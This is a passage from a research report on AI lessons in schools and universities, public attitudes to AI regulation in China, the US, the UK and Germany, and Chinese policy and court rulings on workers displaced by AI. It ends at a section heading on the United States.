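Most of the evidence on actual lessons comes from official announcements and newspaper reports, which tend to describe the best-equipped schools. In *北京市再添50所人工智能标杆校* (2026), Beijing Daily (北京日报) reports the city's claims that AI lessons now reach all 1.83 million pupils in more than 1,400 schools and that the "coverage" of AI use among pupils is 91%. Neither figure shows how many lessons a pupil had or what was in them.

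The lessons journalists describe are practical and cheerful. At a Suzhou high school, a new course in autumn 2026 opened with a lesson called "AI and life", which the teacher began with examples of face unlock on phones and song recommendations (Guangming Daily (光明日报), *当AI叩响课堂的门*, 2026). Fifth-graders in Beijing made faces at a camera to see whether AI could tell happy from angry, and their teacher then talked about using AI safely (Huang and Li, 2025). Another Beijing class built an agent that talks as Qian Xuesen, the founder of China's space programme (Xinhua, *Beijing launches AI curriculum to empower students*, 2025).

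Schools usually introduce AI's risks through a particular project. Sixth graders at Zhongguancun No. 3 Primary School in Beijing learn about privacy and data security when they study a school gate that recognises faces, according to Beijing Daily's *新学期北京中小学人工智能通识课升级* (2026). A middle school in the city is working with Huawei on a course about driverless cars, which will start with image recognition. Robotaxis already worry Chinese drivers, so a teacher could easily use the course to discuss job losses.

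Some Chinese educators want more scrutiny of AI. Zheng (2025), writing in a national education newspaper, argues that the most common kind of lesson has pupils try out products, and that they get bored once the novelty fades. He wants schools to teach the underlying mathematics and science. A Beijing headteacher told Feng (2026), in *让课堂变成“问题的孵化器”，专家共议AI通识课落地路径*, that his pupils practise "interrogating" AI and looking for its faults. This may improve their judgement more than a list of prohibitions would.

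What pupils learn must also depend on their teachers, many of whom have no training in AI. Beijing Normal University opened China's first degree for specialist AI teachers only in autumn 2026. At the first class, a visiting teacher from a Tibetan area of Qinghai told China Education Daily (2026) that children from herding families there knew little about AI but were very curious about it.

### American and European school documents

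No American or European document has the reach of the Chinese ones. The nearest is a voluntary AI literacy framework that the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, drew up in 2025 for governments and schools. Mu, Xie and Hu (2026), three Chinese education researchers, list its four areas as engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. Under the 2025 draft, pupils should be able to explain how AI could amplify social biases, describe how much energy it uses and judge whether an AI system fits human values. None of the draft's competences is devoted to job loss or losing control of AI, although a teacher could discuss either when teaching about human values.

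The European framework differs most clearly from Chinese teaching on who might be at fault. Chinese pupils learn mainly what they themselves should not do with AI, while pupils under the European framework are also meant to judge the system and, by implication, the people who built it.

American states write their own standards. The Alabama State Department of Education's *Career and Technical Education* (2022) requires pupils in grades 10 to 12 who take a career and technical AI course to "summarize the ethical and legal effects on humanity" of AI technologies. The phrase is broad enough to include extinction, unemployment or copyright disputes, so teachers can choose what to cover. The same standard also has pupils research AI's impact on business and real-world problems, with the discovery of antibiotics as the example. Alabama's wording is more open than the Chinese ministry's, but not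 necessarily more negative about AI.

AI4K12, a set of voluntary American guidelines developed by computer scientists and teachers, organizes the teaching of AI around five "big ideas". The fifth is AI's impact on society, which includes its effects on employment.

In England, the national curriculum for computing dates from 2013 and does not mention AI. Pupils learn to protect their privacy online, much as Chinese pupils do. Those who choose computer science at 14 may also study AI's risks for the GCSE exams they take at 16. One exam board, Pearson Edexcel, covers the accountability, safety, bias and legal liability of AI systems in its course. The government plans to introduce a revised national curriculum in 2028. Until then, most English pupils learn about AI's risks outside school or from teachers who choose to raise them.

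### University courses and textbooks

Chinese universities have moved quickly to teach AI to students of every subject. In February 2024, Nanjing University announced a compulsory course for all new undergraduates, with values and ethics as one of its three strands, according to Hao (2026), a professor at Shandong University. Other universities soon copied it. Fang (2026), who teaches at Jiangnan University, notes that the University of Southampton in Britain requires a similar course, and that students entering the University of Hong Kong since September 2025 must pass a 13-hour AI literacy course to graduate.

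The textbooks vary in how much they cover beyond the technology. Gou and Ying's (2025) 11-chapter introduction, published by Tsinghua University Press, covers AI's concepts, history, techniques and applications, including DeepSeek and an office-software assistant. The publisher's outline lists no chapter on risk or work. The first of five aims in *XX大学本科生课程教学大纲*, a model syllabus built around another 2025 textbook, includes attention to AI's safety, privacy and legal risks. The other four are technical. A 2024–25 course at South China Normal University ends with a unit on AI and human society and asks students how the technology will affect different industries.

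A newer textbook, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Hello, AI* (2026), is a 14-chapter introduction to AI. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 wrote it on the day the model was released, and the course's professor then reviewed it. The course's first students, earlier that year, were schoolteachers. Claude tells readers to watch for places where its own confidence looks suspicious, and one chapter explains why language models make things up. The opening chapter argues that AI cannot take responsibility. For example, AI may suggest a diagnosis, but a doctor signs it, because society has chosen this arrangement.

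The same chapter says that AI has cut the cost of translation, summaries and first drafts by a factor of 10 to 100, but it does not discuss what happens to translators. The second chapter says that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about his worries over AI, and that Yoshua Bengio now works mainly on safety, but it does not explain what either of them fears. The last chapter, on working alongside AI, returns to responsibility and privacy.

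Some Chinese lecturers do discuss those fears. Mo (2026), of Harbin Engineering University, devoted one of the four parts of a conference talk on general AI education to "Hinton's warning" and aligning AI with human values. In 2023, Peking University researchers led a long survey of alignment that treats keeping AI controllable as one of alignment's four main goals. Specialists in China can therefore study the subject at length, and nothing in these materials suggests that it is forbidden.

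Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, wrote a fuller textbook on the subject in English, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. He sorts catastrophic risks into malicious use, competitive races, accidents in organisations and AI systems that escape control. The book is for people already interested in the subject, so most American students will never read it.

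### Whether lessons change opinion

The few studies that test students before and after AI lessons mostly measure knowledge. Researchers from MIT and Boston College came closer to measuring attitudes with a workshop that taught American pupils of middle-school age about the technology, its ethics and its effects on careers. Afterwards, pupils could recognise bias and had begun to consider how AI might affect their future jobs, and nearly half described AI as more than a technical subject. The workshop was small and had no Chinese counterpart. It shows that children of that age can learn about job displacement, but not whether learning about it makes them more or less afraid.

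Chinese school lessons probably came too late to have caused much of the optimism in the surveys. Chinese respondents already stood out for their optimism in Ipsos's survey of late 2021, before the 2022 standard existed. Beijing's compulsory lessons began four years after that survey, and almost all the adults who answered Ipsos in spring 2026 had left school by then. Public opinion may instead have shaped the lessons, since a government whose citizens already like AI has little reason to dwell on its dangers in class. University courses could have influenced the youngest respondents, but those respondents are a small part of each sample.

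Cities are introducing AI lessons at different times, so researchers could test whether the lessons change pupils' views. Chongqing published its general AI course for all school stages in September 2026, according to the news site Hualong (华龙网) in *AI教育覆盖小学至高中全学段！重庆市“中小学人工智能通识课程”发布* (2026), a year after Beijing's lessons began. Researchers could ask pupils in several cities the same questions about work and safety before a course starts and again a year later. They would need to allow for children's use of AI at home, and for the possibility that pupils give the answers they think their teachers want.

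## What kind of regulation each public wants

Most people in China, the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany want AI to be regulated. Americans, Britons and Germans also want the rules to put safety ahead of innovation, while Chinese respondents show little preference between the two. Chinese respondents care more about who writes the rules, and they want their own government to do it.

The best evidence comes from a conjoint experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg ran in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. The Chinese, American, British and German samples each had between 2,010 and 2,036 people.

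### How the experiment works

Before comparing proposals on AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, respondents read a short text on the benefits and dangers of AI in that area. The workplace text said that AI was replacing people in call centres, warehouses, accounting, translation and programming, and that some people saw this as a path to growth while others feared for jobs.

They then chose between two invented proposals and rated each. For example, one might come from government authorities, apply nationally and aim to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms", while the other came from technology firms, applied internationally and aimed to strengthen technological innovation. A computer picked each feature at random but never showed two identical proposals. The study covers more than 256,000 proposals.

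Because the features vary at random, government proposals are as likely as firms' proposals to aim at safety. If people choose government proposals more often, it must be because they come from the government. The choice is also harder than an ordinary survey question, where people can say they want both safety and innovation.

Lundgren and Tallberg report a marginal mean for each feature, which is the share of proposals with that feature that respondents chose. For example, if respondents see 700 pairs of proposals, 400 pairs might have one proposal that aims at safety and one that aims at innovation, 150 might have two safety proposals, and 150 might have two innovation proposals. If respondents pick safety in 240 of the 400 mixed pairs, they choose 390 of the 700 safety proposals (240 plus one from each of the 150 safety pairs), so the marginal mean for safety is 55.7%. For innovation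 it is 310 out of 700, or 44.3%, so the gap is 11.4 points.

The gap is smaller than a 60–40 preference might suggest because pairs of proposals with the same aim split evenly. In the real experiment, as in this example, the two proposals shared any given feature about 43% of the time, so the gap would have been only 57 points even if everyone had chosen safety whenever only one proposal aimed at it.

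### How strongly people support regulation

Before the experiment, respondents rated how much they agreed that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.59 in China, 5.54 in the UK, 5.40 in the US and 5.30 in Germany. India had the lowest average, at 4.77, still above the midpoint of 4.

China's first place is uncertain, partly because the Chinese sample was better off than the Western ones, and people with higher incomes and more education tended to support regulation more. The low-income group made up 11% of respondents in China, compared with 54% in the UK and 49% in the US. After Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for such characteristics and for attitudes to AI, Chinese support was about 0.3 points below British support and level with American support. Chinese answers also varied unusually little, which suggests that agreement was widespread but mild.

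*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries, found that 63% of Chinese respondents thought AI regulation was needed, compared with 80% in the UK, 72% in the US and 71% in Germany. Only a handful of countries had a lower share than China.

The two surveys may disagree because people who are satisfied with existing rules can take a question about whether regulation is needed to mean whether more is needed. In the Melbourne survey, 69% of Chinese respondents thought current laws and safeguards were adequate, compared with 33% in the UK and Germany, 32% in France and 29% in the US. In China, 49% knew of a law or policy on AI in their country, while fewer than 17% did in the US, the UK and Germany. Chinese respondents who say AI requires regulation may be approving of what the government already does, but Americans who say so are more likely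 to mean that there is too little.

### Safety, authority and reach

Across all seven countries, respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12.5 points. By the arithmetic above, they chose safety about 61% of the time when the two proposals had different aims. They preferred government to technology firms and international to national rules much more weakly, by about three points each. The table gives the gaps for the four countries, in percentage points.

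| Preference | China | US | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety over innovation | 1.3 | 16.8 | 22.2 | 21.0 |
| Government over technology firms | 10.5 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| International over national rules | –4.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

The Chinese preference for safety is not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If Chinese people had no preference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The preference becomes significant without the weights that correct the sample's make-up. Either way, it is small. The true gap is plausibly between zero and just under three points, and even three points would be less than a fifth of the American gap. When they had to choose between the two aims, Chinese respondents picked safety about 51% of the time and British respondents about 69%.

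India also preferred safety only weakly, by 3 points. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in countries with large AI industries and lower incomes give more weight to growth. Brazil and South Africa, which are not leading AI countries, preferred safety by larger margins of 9 and 14 points.

Respondents in all four countries in the table prefer government to company authority, but the preference is about twice as strong in China as in Germany or the UK, and nearly four times as strong as in the US. Chinese respondents also prefer national to international rules, which matters for treaties. Americans have no clear preference between the two.

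Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates can also predict how often respondents would choose a whole proposal over another drawn at random. The table covers five of the eight possible combinations.

| Proposal | China | US | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, government, international | 54% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Safety, government, national | 58% | 60% | 62% | 61% |
| Innovation, government, national | 57% | 43% | 40% | 40% |
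| Safety, technology firms, international | 43% | 57% | 60% | 60% |
| Innovation, technology firms, national | 46% | 40% | 35% | 35% |

Chinese respondents like national government rules almost equally whether the aim is safety or innovation. Western respondents prefer safety rules written by technology firms to innovation rules written by the government.

Lundgren and Tallberg compare the first combination to the EU's AI Act and the last to the current American approach, which relies heavily on companies regulating themselves. That last combination is the least popular of the eight among Americans too. Lundgren and Tallberg describe China's approach as partly out of step with public preferences, but they are comparing it with the seven-country average. Chinese respondents' favourite combinations are the ones led by their national government.

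### Rules for AI at work

For workplace proposals, respondents across the seven countries preferred safety by 12 points, about the same as for policing (12) and warfare (14). In the workplace they had no clear preference between government and companies, but they preferred government by five points for policing and three for warfare. This may be because people think employers understand their own workplaces, or because they do not see workplace AI as a matter for the state.

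Chinese respondents preferred government authority in all three areas, including the workplace, while Brazilians and South Africans slightly preferred that companies regulate AI at work. The preference for international rules was only two points for the workplace, compared with five for warfare.

Support for regulating AI did not differ significantly between workers in different occupations. Lundgren and Tallberg take this as a sign that people in all occupations worry about job losses. Another possibility is that people don't associate "regulation" with protecting jobs, so a translator whose job is threatened by AI may be no more likely than a nurse to support it.

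The aim of "people's safety against AI harms" is also ambiguous in the workplace. Respondents had just read that AI could replace many jobs, so some may have counted unemployment as a harm, while others may have thought of injuries or surveillance. The experiment therefore can't show whether Chinese respondents, half of whom expect AI to take their job, want rules that would prevent that.

### Trust in one's own government to regulate AI

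In the published results of the 2025 Ipsos survey, Americans had the least trust in their own government to regulate AI, at 31%. According to Stanford HAI, the figures for other Western countries were 39% in Great Britain, 42% in France, 49% in Germany, 50% in Italy, 55% in Spain and 61% in Poland.

Stanford HAI gives no Chinese figure for this question, though it does for others from the same survey. The closest substitute is a Melbourne survey question about how confident people were that their government would develop and use AI in the public's best interests. China was among six countries where between 65% and 90% had at least moderate confidence. In the US, half or more had little confidence. But the Melbourne question covers only the government's own use of AI, and people may trust officials to run a good health app without trusting them to regulate companies such as Tencent.

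Pew Research Center (2025) found higher Western trust than Ipsos did when it asked how much people trusted each of several "countries and organizations" to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the US, 44% had at least some trust in their own country and 47% had little or none. In Germany, about two-thirds or more trusted their own country, while 49% told Ipsos that they trusted their government. Pew's figures may be higher because people can trust their country's courts and agencies more than the politicians in office, and because Pew counted "some trust" as trust. Americans trusted the EU to regulate AI (43%) about as much as their own country.

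Trust seems to affect who people want to regulate AI more than whether they want it regulated. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in government and support for regulation, but people who trusted their government more had a stronger preference for giving authority to governments rather than companies. That fits the strong Chinese preference for government and the weak American one, since Americans distrust both the government and the companies.

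### How strict and how fast

In every US state, more people worry that AI regulation will be too weak than that it will be too strict. In a 2025 survey of all 50 states, reported by Stanford HAI, 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and about a third were not sure.

Older Americans were the most worried about weak rules. Among people aged 65 and over, 51% thought regulation would not go far enough and 16% thought it would go too far. Americans aged 18 to 29 were almost evenly divided, at 38% and 35%, although they are more afraid than older Americans of losing their jobs to AI. They also use AI more, and some may fear that rules would restrict tools they rely on.

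Republicans and Democrats differ only slightly. Both were more likely to fear weak rules, and Ipsos found in 2026 that neither party had a significant advantage on AI. A candidate who proposes stricter rules therefore has potential supporters in both parties.

Americans are also more willing than Chinese people to slow AI down. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, about three-quarters of respondents wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, while about a third of respondents in two Chinese surveys supported a six-month pause. The surveys' dates and samples differ, but the gap is large.

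In other Western countries, few people think that regulation has gone too far. Across the richer countries in the Melbourne survey, 20% agreed that there was too much regulation of AI and 45% disagreed. In the emerging economies, a group that includes China, 38% agreed and 32% disagreed. The share of Germans who called existing safeguards adequate fell by ten points between 2022 and 2024. Ipsos reports in *The British reserve* that the British strongly want transparency and control.

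Western support for strict rules depends on what people think they would give up. In a survey Ipsos ran for Google in autumn 2025, respondents chose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI and protecting industries through regulation. Most chose advancing science in France (65%), Germany (63%), the UK (54%) and the US (53%). Yet in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment a few months later, Germans and Britons had the strongest preference for safety over innovation.

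Google's question set curing diseases against protecting industries, while the experiment set innovation in general against people's safety. A German could, without contradiction, want AI to find new medicines, want rules against dangerous systems and not want to protect car makers from competition. Neither result alone shows whether Germans favour strict regulation.

### Why optimists want rules

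In the Melbourne survey, 92% of Chinese respondents accepted or approved of AI and only 10% thought its risks outweighed its benefits. But KPMG also reports that 67% were concerned about bad outcomes from AI, 51% had experienced or seen such outcomes, and 86% wanted laws and action against AI-generated misinformation.

These answers are compatible because people can like something and still want it regulated. For example, a parent who is pleased with an AI tutor may still want the law to stop it from collecting her child's data.

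Rules may help make people optimistic about AI. Across the countries in the Melbourne survey, 84% of people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws or policies governed its use. People who thought existing rules were adequate were also much more likely to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match). That could explain part of China's optimism, since most Chinese respondents believe the safeguards are already in place. But liking AI may also lead people to assume, without checking, that the rules are good enough.

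Pessimism about AI only weakly predicts support for regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, the correlation between seeing AI as a risk and supporting regulation is only 0.11. People who see AI as a risk support regulation most, but those who see it as an opportunity support it more than those who see it as neither. Support seems to be lowest among people without strong views.

Perceived risk matters more for what people want regulation to achieve. Respondents who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to harm them personally, more strongly preferred safety over innovation. Of the seven publics, the Chinese were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity, which probably explains much of their weak preference for safety.

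### The limits of invented proposals

Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to differences in how people use rating scales. Such differences can distort ordinary surveys, but the experiment avoids this problem by having respondents choose between two proposals, so they can't agree with both. Careless answers don't seem to have distorted the results either. About 39% of respondents failed an attention check, and those who passed had similar or slightly stronger preferences.

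Self-censorship is harder to rule out. The two clearest Chinese preferences, for "government authorities" and "national level", are also the politically safe answers in China. Respondents had some cover, because they could choose a proposal for regulation by technology firms and claim to have liked its other features, but not all of them will have thought of that. The true Chinese preference for government over companies may therefore be smaller than 10 points.

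Lundgren and Tallberg also found that respondents with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety and more about government authority than those with none of these. If the Chinese panel has too many such people, the experiment may understate how much ordinary Chinese people care about safety. However, the high-income group was far more common in the Chinese and Indian samples than in the Western ones, so part of the gap between classes may reflect differences between countries.

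The proposals leave out most of what people argue about in real regulation, including what a company would have to do, who would check, and how the rules would affect prices, jobs or growth. They also treat safety and innovation as alternatives, although a rule on testing might serve both by making people more willing to use AI. Respondents could not choose no regulation, though they could give both proposals low ratings.

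Even the features may mean different things in different countries. For an American, rules written by technology firms mean that OpenAI or Google would police itself. In China, where the state can discipline any company, such rules may seem pointless or just another way for the government to get what it wants. The Chinese word for "safety", 安全, also means "security", so a Chinese respondent may have thought of crime or national defence where a Briton thought of a dangerous product.

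## How public worry over jobs reaches the rules

In China, public worry about AI and jobs has contributed to rulings against employers who replaced staff with AI, and to a national policy document in October 2026. In the United States, it has led to campaign promises, union contracts and bills. European workers still rely mostly on redundancy laws that predate AI. The Chinese document is the broadest of these measures, but it does not require employers to keep workers.

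### The robotaxi dispute in Wuhan

In 2024 the technology company Baidu was expanding its driverless taxi service, Radish Run (萝卜快跑), in the central Chinese city of Wuhan. Ride-hailing apps had been cutting into taxi drivers' income for years. In late June a Wuhan taxi company published a letter about its shrinking margins and its drivers' falling earnings. Most of the letter concerned the apps, but people online argued about its accusation that technology firms were "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers.

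A couple of weeks later, a Baidu robotaxi hit a pedestrian. People disagreed about who was to blame, because the pedestrian had been jaywalking and was not seriously hurt. But the argument about livelihoods kept growing and became a top trending topic on Chinese social media.

Sheehan was told about an unconfirmed strike in which drivers may also have paralysed the robotaxi service by hailing cars and cancelling at the last minute. He thinks it would be unusual for censors to remove every trace of such an event. But he gives the story some credence because it would explain why a short quarrel on social media had such a large effect on officials. The Party pays close attention to collective action, especially over economic harm.

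His evidence for that effect is that several influential members of China's AI policy community told him, separately and at different times, that the dispute had made officials take job losses and the public's fear of them seriously. These accounts are second-hand and anonymous, but it would be odd for several people to have invented the same cause.

In Sheehan's informal ranking by about a dozen policy advisers, employment also rose from sixth of seven AI risks in early 2024, a few months before the Wuhan dispute, to second in early 2026. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, and it can't isolate the dispute's effect, since the job market stayed weak and AI improved a great deal between the two dates.

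### Two years of documents

The table lists the main official steps on AI and employment after the dispute.

| Date | Document | What officials said about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | "AI+" plan | Strengthen employment risk assessments for AI applications |
| September 2025 | AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 | AI is sharply reducing demand for traditional labour |
| Autumn 2025 | National standard on generative AI | Guidance on carrying out the assessments |
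| January 2026 | Labour ministry announcement | A document on AI and employment will follow |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Address the impact of AI on employment |
| June 2026 | Five-year employment plan | Assess how major policies and projects affect jobs |
| October 2026 | State Council General Office, Opinion No. 29 | 18 tasks on AI and employment |

An employment risk assessment examines how an AI application will affect jobs. When Sheehan saw the term in the AI+ plan, he assumed nobody would put it into practice. A couple of months later, the standards group that handles AI's social effects finalised guidance on how to conduct these assessments for generative AI. The guidance is general and voluntary, but Chinese technology rules often start this way. The duty to label AI-generated content first appeared in a 2021 regulation that officials barely enforced, and they did not settle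 the details until the autumn of 2025.

The wording also became blunter. In the first safety framework, in 2024, officials wrote that AI was "transforming traditional views on employment". A year later they wrote of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". In November 2025 *Study Times*, the newspaper of the school that trains senior Party officials, published an article by Gong Piming, a researcher at a state planning think tank. He warned that generative AI would replace office workers as well as manual ones, and that employment law had fallen behind. Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI* translates the article and notes that provinces were acting too. Hunan made reducing the impact on employment an explicit goal of its own AI+ plan.

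According to the Caixin reporter Tang Hanyu (2026), the State Council's employment plan of June 2026 told officials to be cautious about any policy that would noticeably shrink employment, and stressed the duty of state-owned firms to hire. On 10 October, Li Zhong, vice minister of human resources and social security, announced an initiative on AI and employment at a press conference (*China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances*, 2026). Opinion No. 29 is dated 16 October, and the government published it a week later.

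It is almost certainly the document that the labour ministry promised in January. The text doesn't mention the promise, but it covers the same subject, and the ministry will help coordinate the work. It comes from a higher level than the ministry, since the State Council's General Office issued it to every ministry and province.

### What the October 2026 document asks for

In *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, Zhang and Fan (2026) write that the plan aims to shift from dealing with layoffs afterwards to limiting them beforehand. Two of the 18 tasks in the General Office's Opinion No. 29 (2026) deal most directly with job displacement, and they contain three main measures.

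- Officials should introduce AI first in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. In labour-intensive industries they should control its "scope, intensity and pace".
- Firms that adopt AI on a large scale are "encouraged" to try an unemployment buffer period (失业缓冲期), in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other work.
- When an AI project needs government approval to enter a market and could cause a large loss of jobs, reviewers should assess the employment risk at the same time. For other projects they should do so as circumstances allow.

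The rule on approvals would probably cover a robotaxi service, because the service needs permission to operate. Officials could then consider the drivers' jobs before the cars arrived, which they did not do in Wuhan.

The General Office also wants a special survey to track how many jobs AI creates and replaces, wider injury insurance for gig workers, and action against employers whose algorithms discriminate or violate workers' right to rest. The document's first four tasks, however, are about spreading AI faster and creating jobs in the AI industry. It also promotes using AI in labour arbitration, which many workers would use to challenge a dismissal.

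None of this binds companies. In *人工智能就业风险审查*, a commentary for the newsletter Internet Law Review, Zhang Ying (2026) points out that the Opinion is neither a law nor an administrative regulation. It does not define a "large" impact on employment, prescribe an assessment method or set a penalty. She expects ministries and local governments to turn the assessments into practical requirements within one or two years, and advises firms to start keeping records of how each AI project affects jobs.

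The Opinion includes some ideas that others had already proposed but leaves out the most expensive ones. At the 2025 session of China's legislature, Liu Qingfeng, the head of the AI company iFLYTEK, suggested a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs and a system to monitor job losses. The Opinion has rough equivalents of both, although its buffer period has no set length. Lü Guoquan of the official trade union federation pointed to practices in Spain, South Korea and Japan, including a ban on replacing more than 30% of the workers in one position and a levy of 0.5% to 3% to fund unemployment benefits. The Opinion includes neither. Liu also proposed special insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI, but the Opinion offers them only the ordinary unemployment benefit, and only if they are insured.

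It also specifies no amount for buffer periods or retraining. According to Stephen G., the central government committed 100 billion yuan between 2016 and 2020, about 77,000 yuan per worker, to support an estimated 1.3 million displaced coal workers. Local governments also contributed, but many are now too deep in debt to do so again.

### Why adopting AI does not justify a dismissal

In China, the rules that cost employers money come from ordinary labour law. An employer can dismiss someone if a "material change in objective circumstances" since they signed the contract means it can no longer be carried out, and the two sides can't agree on a new one. Several employers have argued that AI is such a change.

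One of them was a technology company in Beijing that had employed a man named Liu since July 2009 to collect map data by hand. In early 2024 it switched to automated collection and closed his department, then dismissed him at the end of the year. Liu took the case to arbitration, which in China normally comes before a lawsuit.

The arbitrators relied on guidance from Beijing's high court and arbitration commission. Under that guidance, a material change must be something neither side could foresee when they signed, such as a natural disaster or a new law that forces a firm to relocate or stop production. Adopting AI is the company's own decision. According to Beijing Daily, the company had passed the normal risk of technological change on to Liu by dismissing him. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) adds that the company couldn't prove it had tried to agree a new contract with him, and that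 two courts upheld the award.

Liu received 791,815 yuan, or about $114,000. Normal severance in China is one month's pay for each year of service, and compensation for unlawful dismissal is twice that. He had worked there for about fifteen and a half years, so the award equals about 31 months' pay at roughly 25,500 yuan a month, assuming the legal cap on severance for high earners did not apply.

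The Beijing labour bureau published the case on 26 December 2025 in its list of the year's ten typical disputes. These cases do not bind courts as precedents do in England or the United States. But arbitrators usually look to earlier decisions that their local high court, arbitration commission and labour bureau have endorsed, and a Beijing lawyer expected this one to influence other provinces, especially in the north. Officials choose which cases to publicise, so employers can also learn from the list what the government wants.

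The best-known later case comes from Hangzhou and became public at the end of April 2026. Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month supervising quality checks on the answers of AI language models. When the models no longer needed his checks, his employer offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that he won at arbitration and that the company then sued, lost, and lost its appeal. He received more than 260,000 yuan.

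Hangzhou's intermediate court held that employers may upgrade their technology but must protect their workers' rights. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) calls the ruling an implicit warning to other employers. The judges suggested retraining workers or moving them to a reasonable alternative job, according to Caixin Global (2026).

In Guangzhou, a firm cut a graphic designer's job after introducing AI drawing software. The court noted that the firm still employed another kind of designer, and that it had discussed severance with the worker but offered no AI training. Zhang Ying concludes from the three cases that an employer has to show that the job is permanently gone, that it tried retraining and transferring the worker, and that it made a reasonable offer.

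### How firms can avoid the rulings

These rulings depend on the reason an employer gives. A company that cites poor performance, a reorganisation or falling business can avoid the question of AI, and the court will then mainly check whether it followed the right procedure. Companies that admit to replacing people with AI are the most likely to lose, which gives employers a reason to hide it.

Jobs also rarely disappear all at once. Zhang Ying gives the example of a team of ten whose work three people can do with AI. The position still exists, so none of the seven who leave can easily show that AI abolished their job.

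Taylor Wessing notes that the same law also allows mass redundancies for "major technological innovation". The rules for these apply when a firm cuts at least 20 people or a tenth of its staff. The firm must consult the union or the workforce 30 days ahead, report its plan to the labour bureau and pay normal severance. An employer may therefore be able to dismiss 20 people because of new technology even when it could not lawfully dismiss one person for that reason.

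The double compensation is a weak deterrent if few workers claim it. Suppose a firm dismisses 100 people who are each due 100,000 yuan in severance, and pays them nothing. If 30 of them go to arbitration and win double, the firm pays 6 million yuan instead of the 10 million it would have paid by following the law. Ignoring legal costs, it saves money if fewer than half of them claim.

It is unclear how often workers bring claims. Users of the question-and-answer site Zhihu thought that most do not bother, but a friend of Sheehan's told him that such cases are common and that workers often win. Both may be right if the workers who do bring claims tend to have strong cases. Local officials also have mixed motives, since they have to both attract business and enforce labour law.

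Winning also doesn't bring the job back. More than a year after his dismissal, Zhou had not found work that matched his old post.

Few companies can afford to retrain everyone whose job is at risk. The online retailer JD.com expects robots to replace its couriers eventually. In June 2026 it announced that it would send 700,000 manual workers to more than 120 vocational schools to learn skills such as repairing robots. But according to Zhang Ying, it will need only about 10,000 people to maintain robots.

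### The delivery riders as a precedent

Chinese officials have moved faster on other labour disputes. About ten months after the magazine *Renwu* exposed the algorithms that rushed delivery riders, the government told platforms to replace the "strictest algorithm" with a "moderate" one (算法取中) that gives riders more time. A broader regulation then required platforms to file details of their recommendation algorithms with the authorities.

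Getting from the Wuhan letter to Opinion No. 29 took almost 28 months, and the result is weaker. The riders' problem was easier to solve because a few large platforms controlled delivery times and could loosen them without giving up their business. Almost any employer can replace staff with AI, and the government wants firms to adopt it. An effective limit on displacement would therefore conflict with the government's own targets, while slower deliveries conflicted only with the platforms' profits.

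### Whether Beijing responds to opinion or manages it

The Chinese measures may be a response to public worry or an attempt to calm it. The main evidence that they are a response is the account Sheehan heard about Wuhan and the rulings that have made employers pay for something workers were complaining about. A government that only wanted to calm the public would not need to make firms pay individual employees hundreds of thousands of yuan.

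Chinese officials and state media also offer plenty of reassurance. At the end of Opinion No. 29, the General Office tells ministries to strengthen "publicity and guidance" and create a good social atmosphere for employment. This is a stock phrase in Chinese policy documents, so it is weak evidence by itself. But Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) follows its account of the measures by reporting that AI-related job postings on one recruitment platform had risen by 789% in a year. In Beijing Daily, Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, said there was no need to exaggerate people's anxiety about being replaced.

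Zhang Jie also warned that while the internet mainly connected people, AI excels at replacing them and challenges the whole traditional system of employment. Wei Qijia, a researcher at a centre under the state planning commission, cautioned against both exaggerating the problem and avoiding it, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). He proposed regulating job displacement that has no corresponding benefit to society. The state press printed these comments, which suggests that officials want to do more than manage opinion.

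Officials may also have acted for reasons that had little to do with public opinion. In 2023 or 2024 China's leaders gave the job of coordinating AI policy to the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, which has to worry about employment whatever people say online. Sheehan also reports a rumour that He Lifeng, the vice premier who used to run the commission, became personally concerned and ordered a study. High youth unemployment would have troubled the leadership even without the Wuhan dispute.

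Public anger probably put the issue on the agenda, while officials and their advisers decided what to do about it. Their decisions have not slowed AI much, since the AI+ targets are unchanged and robotaxis now run in more than a dozen cities. Sheehan guesses that the authorities see the limits on dismissals as a way to buy time rather than a permanent solution. That would respond to public worry, but it also benefits the government, because slower layoffs cause less unrest.

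Despite the measures, more workers expected AI to take their job in the spring of 2026 than a year earlier. Ipsos interviewed them about three months after the Beijing case became public.

### Elections, bills and unions in the United States

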